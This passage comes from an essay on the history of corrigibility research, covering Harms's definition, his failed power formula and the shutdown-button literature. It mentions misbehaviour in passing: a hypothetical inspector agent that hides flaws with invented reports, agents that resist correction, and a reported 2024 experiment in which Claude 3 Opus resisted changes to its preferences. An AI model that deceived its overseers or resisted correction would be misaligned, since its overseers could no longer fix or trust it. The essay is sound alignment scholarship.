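Harms has made the most ambitious attempt at the wider problem. He defines an agent as corrigible if it robustly acts to give its principal, the person or group it answers to, the power to freely fix flaws in how it is built, what it thinks and what it does. It should also avoid creating problems that the principal didn't foresee. "Freely" rules out manipulation, because a person whose choices the agent is steering isn't free. "Robustly" means that a damaged agent should either keep behaving this way or stop and report the damage, as a good maker of spacecraft parts would halt production rather than deliver faulty ones.

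The bridge inspector that invents reports meets the button requirements but fails this test, because engineers can't fix a flaw that its reports hide from them.

Harms argues that obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be shut down all come from one property, corrigibility. He wants developers to train for it alone, without other goals or moral values. An agent that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist any correction that would slow the cure, whereas an agent that wants only to be corrigible would work on the cure because its principal asked. He also hopes that an almost corrigible agent would help people correct it further, an idea similar to Christiano's basin of attraction. Unlike Christiano, he doesn't expect corrigibility to appear by itself in systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms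 (2025) set out the proposal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products.

Harms also tried to capture the idea in a formula, but the formula failed. Roughly, he measured a person's power over an outcome by picking a wish at random and scoring two outcomes by that wish, first the outcome if she acted on it and then the outcome if she acted on her real wish. Her power was the first score minus the second, and the agent would maximise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea, that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that a wrecked kitchen is worth −10. An obedient robot brings whatever she asks for. A second robot knows which drink she really wants, brings the other one if she asks for it, and wrecks the kitchen if she asks for the one she wants. By the formula, the second robot gives her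 more power, an average of 5.5 against 0.5.

| | Obedient robot | Wrecking robot |
|---|---|---|
| The random wish matches her real one | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| The random wish differs from her real one | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The robot that wrecks the kitchen scores eleven times as much. Since people nearly always ask for what they want, it would wreck the kitchen nearly every time. Harms reported the mistake in November 2025 and told readers to keep the formula only as a cautionary example. Dropping the subtraction would help, but an agent given an ambiguous request might then gather power to serve whatever people typically want until the ambiguity was resolved.

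The fault is a minus sign in front of somebody's values. The same fault spoiled utility indifference, and Arbital's rule of thumb warns against it. Harms says he found it while working through a toy problem he had been asked to try. This counts against the worry that toy models keep researchers from the wider problem. Here the wider work went wrong because too little time had been spent on a small case.

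He also has doubts about the basin. Two minds can be almost equally corrigible but built very differently. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, developers might get very close and then find that the last improvement required a completely different kind of system, which could go wrong in new ways. He still thinks corrigibility is the best target for anyone who insists on building such an AI. His former colleague Jeremy Gillen is sceptical that aiming at it would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt, and they argued about this in *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025).

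### Other reasons for the lack of progress

The wider work exists, but there is little of it and most of it is informal. The simplest explanation is a shortage of people. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility, and that he knew of no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested his own proposal. The first claim probably depends on what counts as corrigibility, since Thornley and his colleagues were already training agents to be neutral about shutdown. But if very few people worked on either problem, the button can't have diverted many of them. MIRI points out that nobody offered researchers on this problem anything like the seven-figure salaries available for making AI more capable.

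Another explanation is that the wider problem is hard to formalise. Holtman's work is unusually clear evidence for this. He knew of Yudkowsky's suggestion that an agent needs something like humility, but wrote that he wouldn't know how to begin formalising it, so his paper formalises indifference instead. He chose the problem on which he could prove something, and would presumably have made a similar choice if nobody had mentioned a button. The button did matter in one respect, because the 2015 paper gave him a list of requirements and a half-working method to improve.

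Researchers may also have done some of the missing work under other names. The wiki page lists low-impact agents, AIs that ask when an instruction is ambiguous, and safe ways of describing a plan's results as open problems in corrigibility, but notes that several of them belong under "Limited AI". Thorstad leaves deception out of the shutdown problem and cites a separate literature on deceptive AI, where researchers have no need to cite papers about shutdown buttons.

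Capable language models gave such researchers another reason to leave the formal problem alone, because experiments on these models were more promising than a three-step model for studying what the five requirements omit. An experimenter can record that a model lied without having a formula for deception. In 2024, an experiment showed Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisting a change to its preferences. This tested willingness to be altered, one of the things the requirements omit. MIRI says informed people had expected such resistance since the 2000s.

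### Influence or coincidence

There is fairly strong evidence that the button shaped the formal literature. Several papers copy its requirements and call them corrigibility, and Holtman says he took them to be what the word meant. It is much less certain that the button reduced the total amount of work on manipulation, transparency or repeated correction. The main support for that claim is Harms's suspicion, and the shortage of researchers and the difficulty of the problem would explain the same facts.

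Comparing successors with repair might separate these explanations. Successors are on the button list and repair isn't, but repair looks no harder to formalise, since a researcher could add a loose wire to the 2015 model, along with an action that mends it. If difficulty alone decided what people worked on, the two should have received similar attention. But of the seven later works in the first table, five deal with successors and only Holtman's touches on repair, as we would expect if researchers were working from the list.

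Researchers may instead have dropped repair because they doubted that they wanted it. According to the wiki page, repair isn't part of the main specification because people might prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown to one that actively helps with it.

The seven works compared here are also far too few. A proper count would take every paper that cites the 2015 one and record which requirements it treats formally, which it only discusses, and which it sets aside and why. It would show whether repair is as neglected as it seems, and whether papers on deception became rarer or simply stopped using the word "corrigibility". It couldn't compare the years before and after the button, because Soares and colleagues introduced the wide definition and the toy model in the same paper. The best substitute would be to check whether the researchers who took up the button had previously worked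 on deception or oversight. If most of them came from decision theory or had never worked on AI safety, the button mostly brought in new people rather than drawing researchers away from the wider problem.
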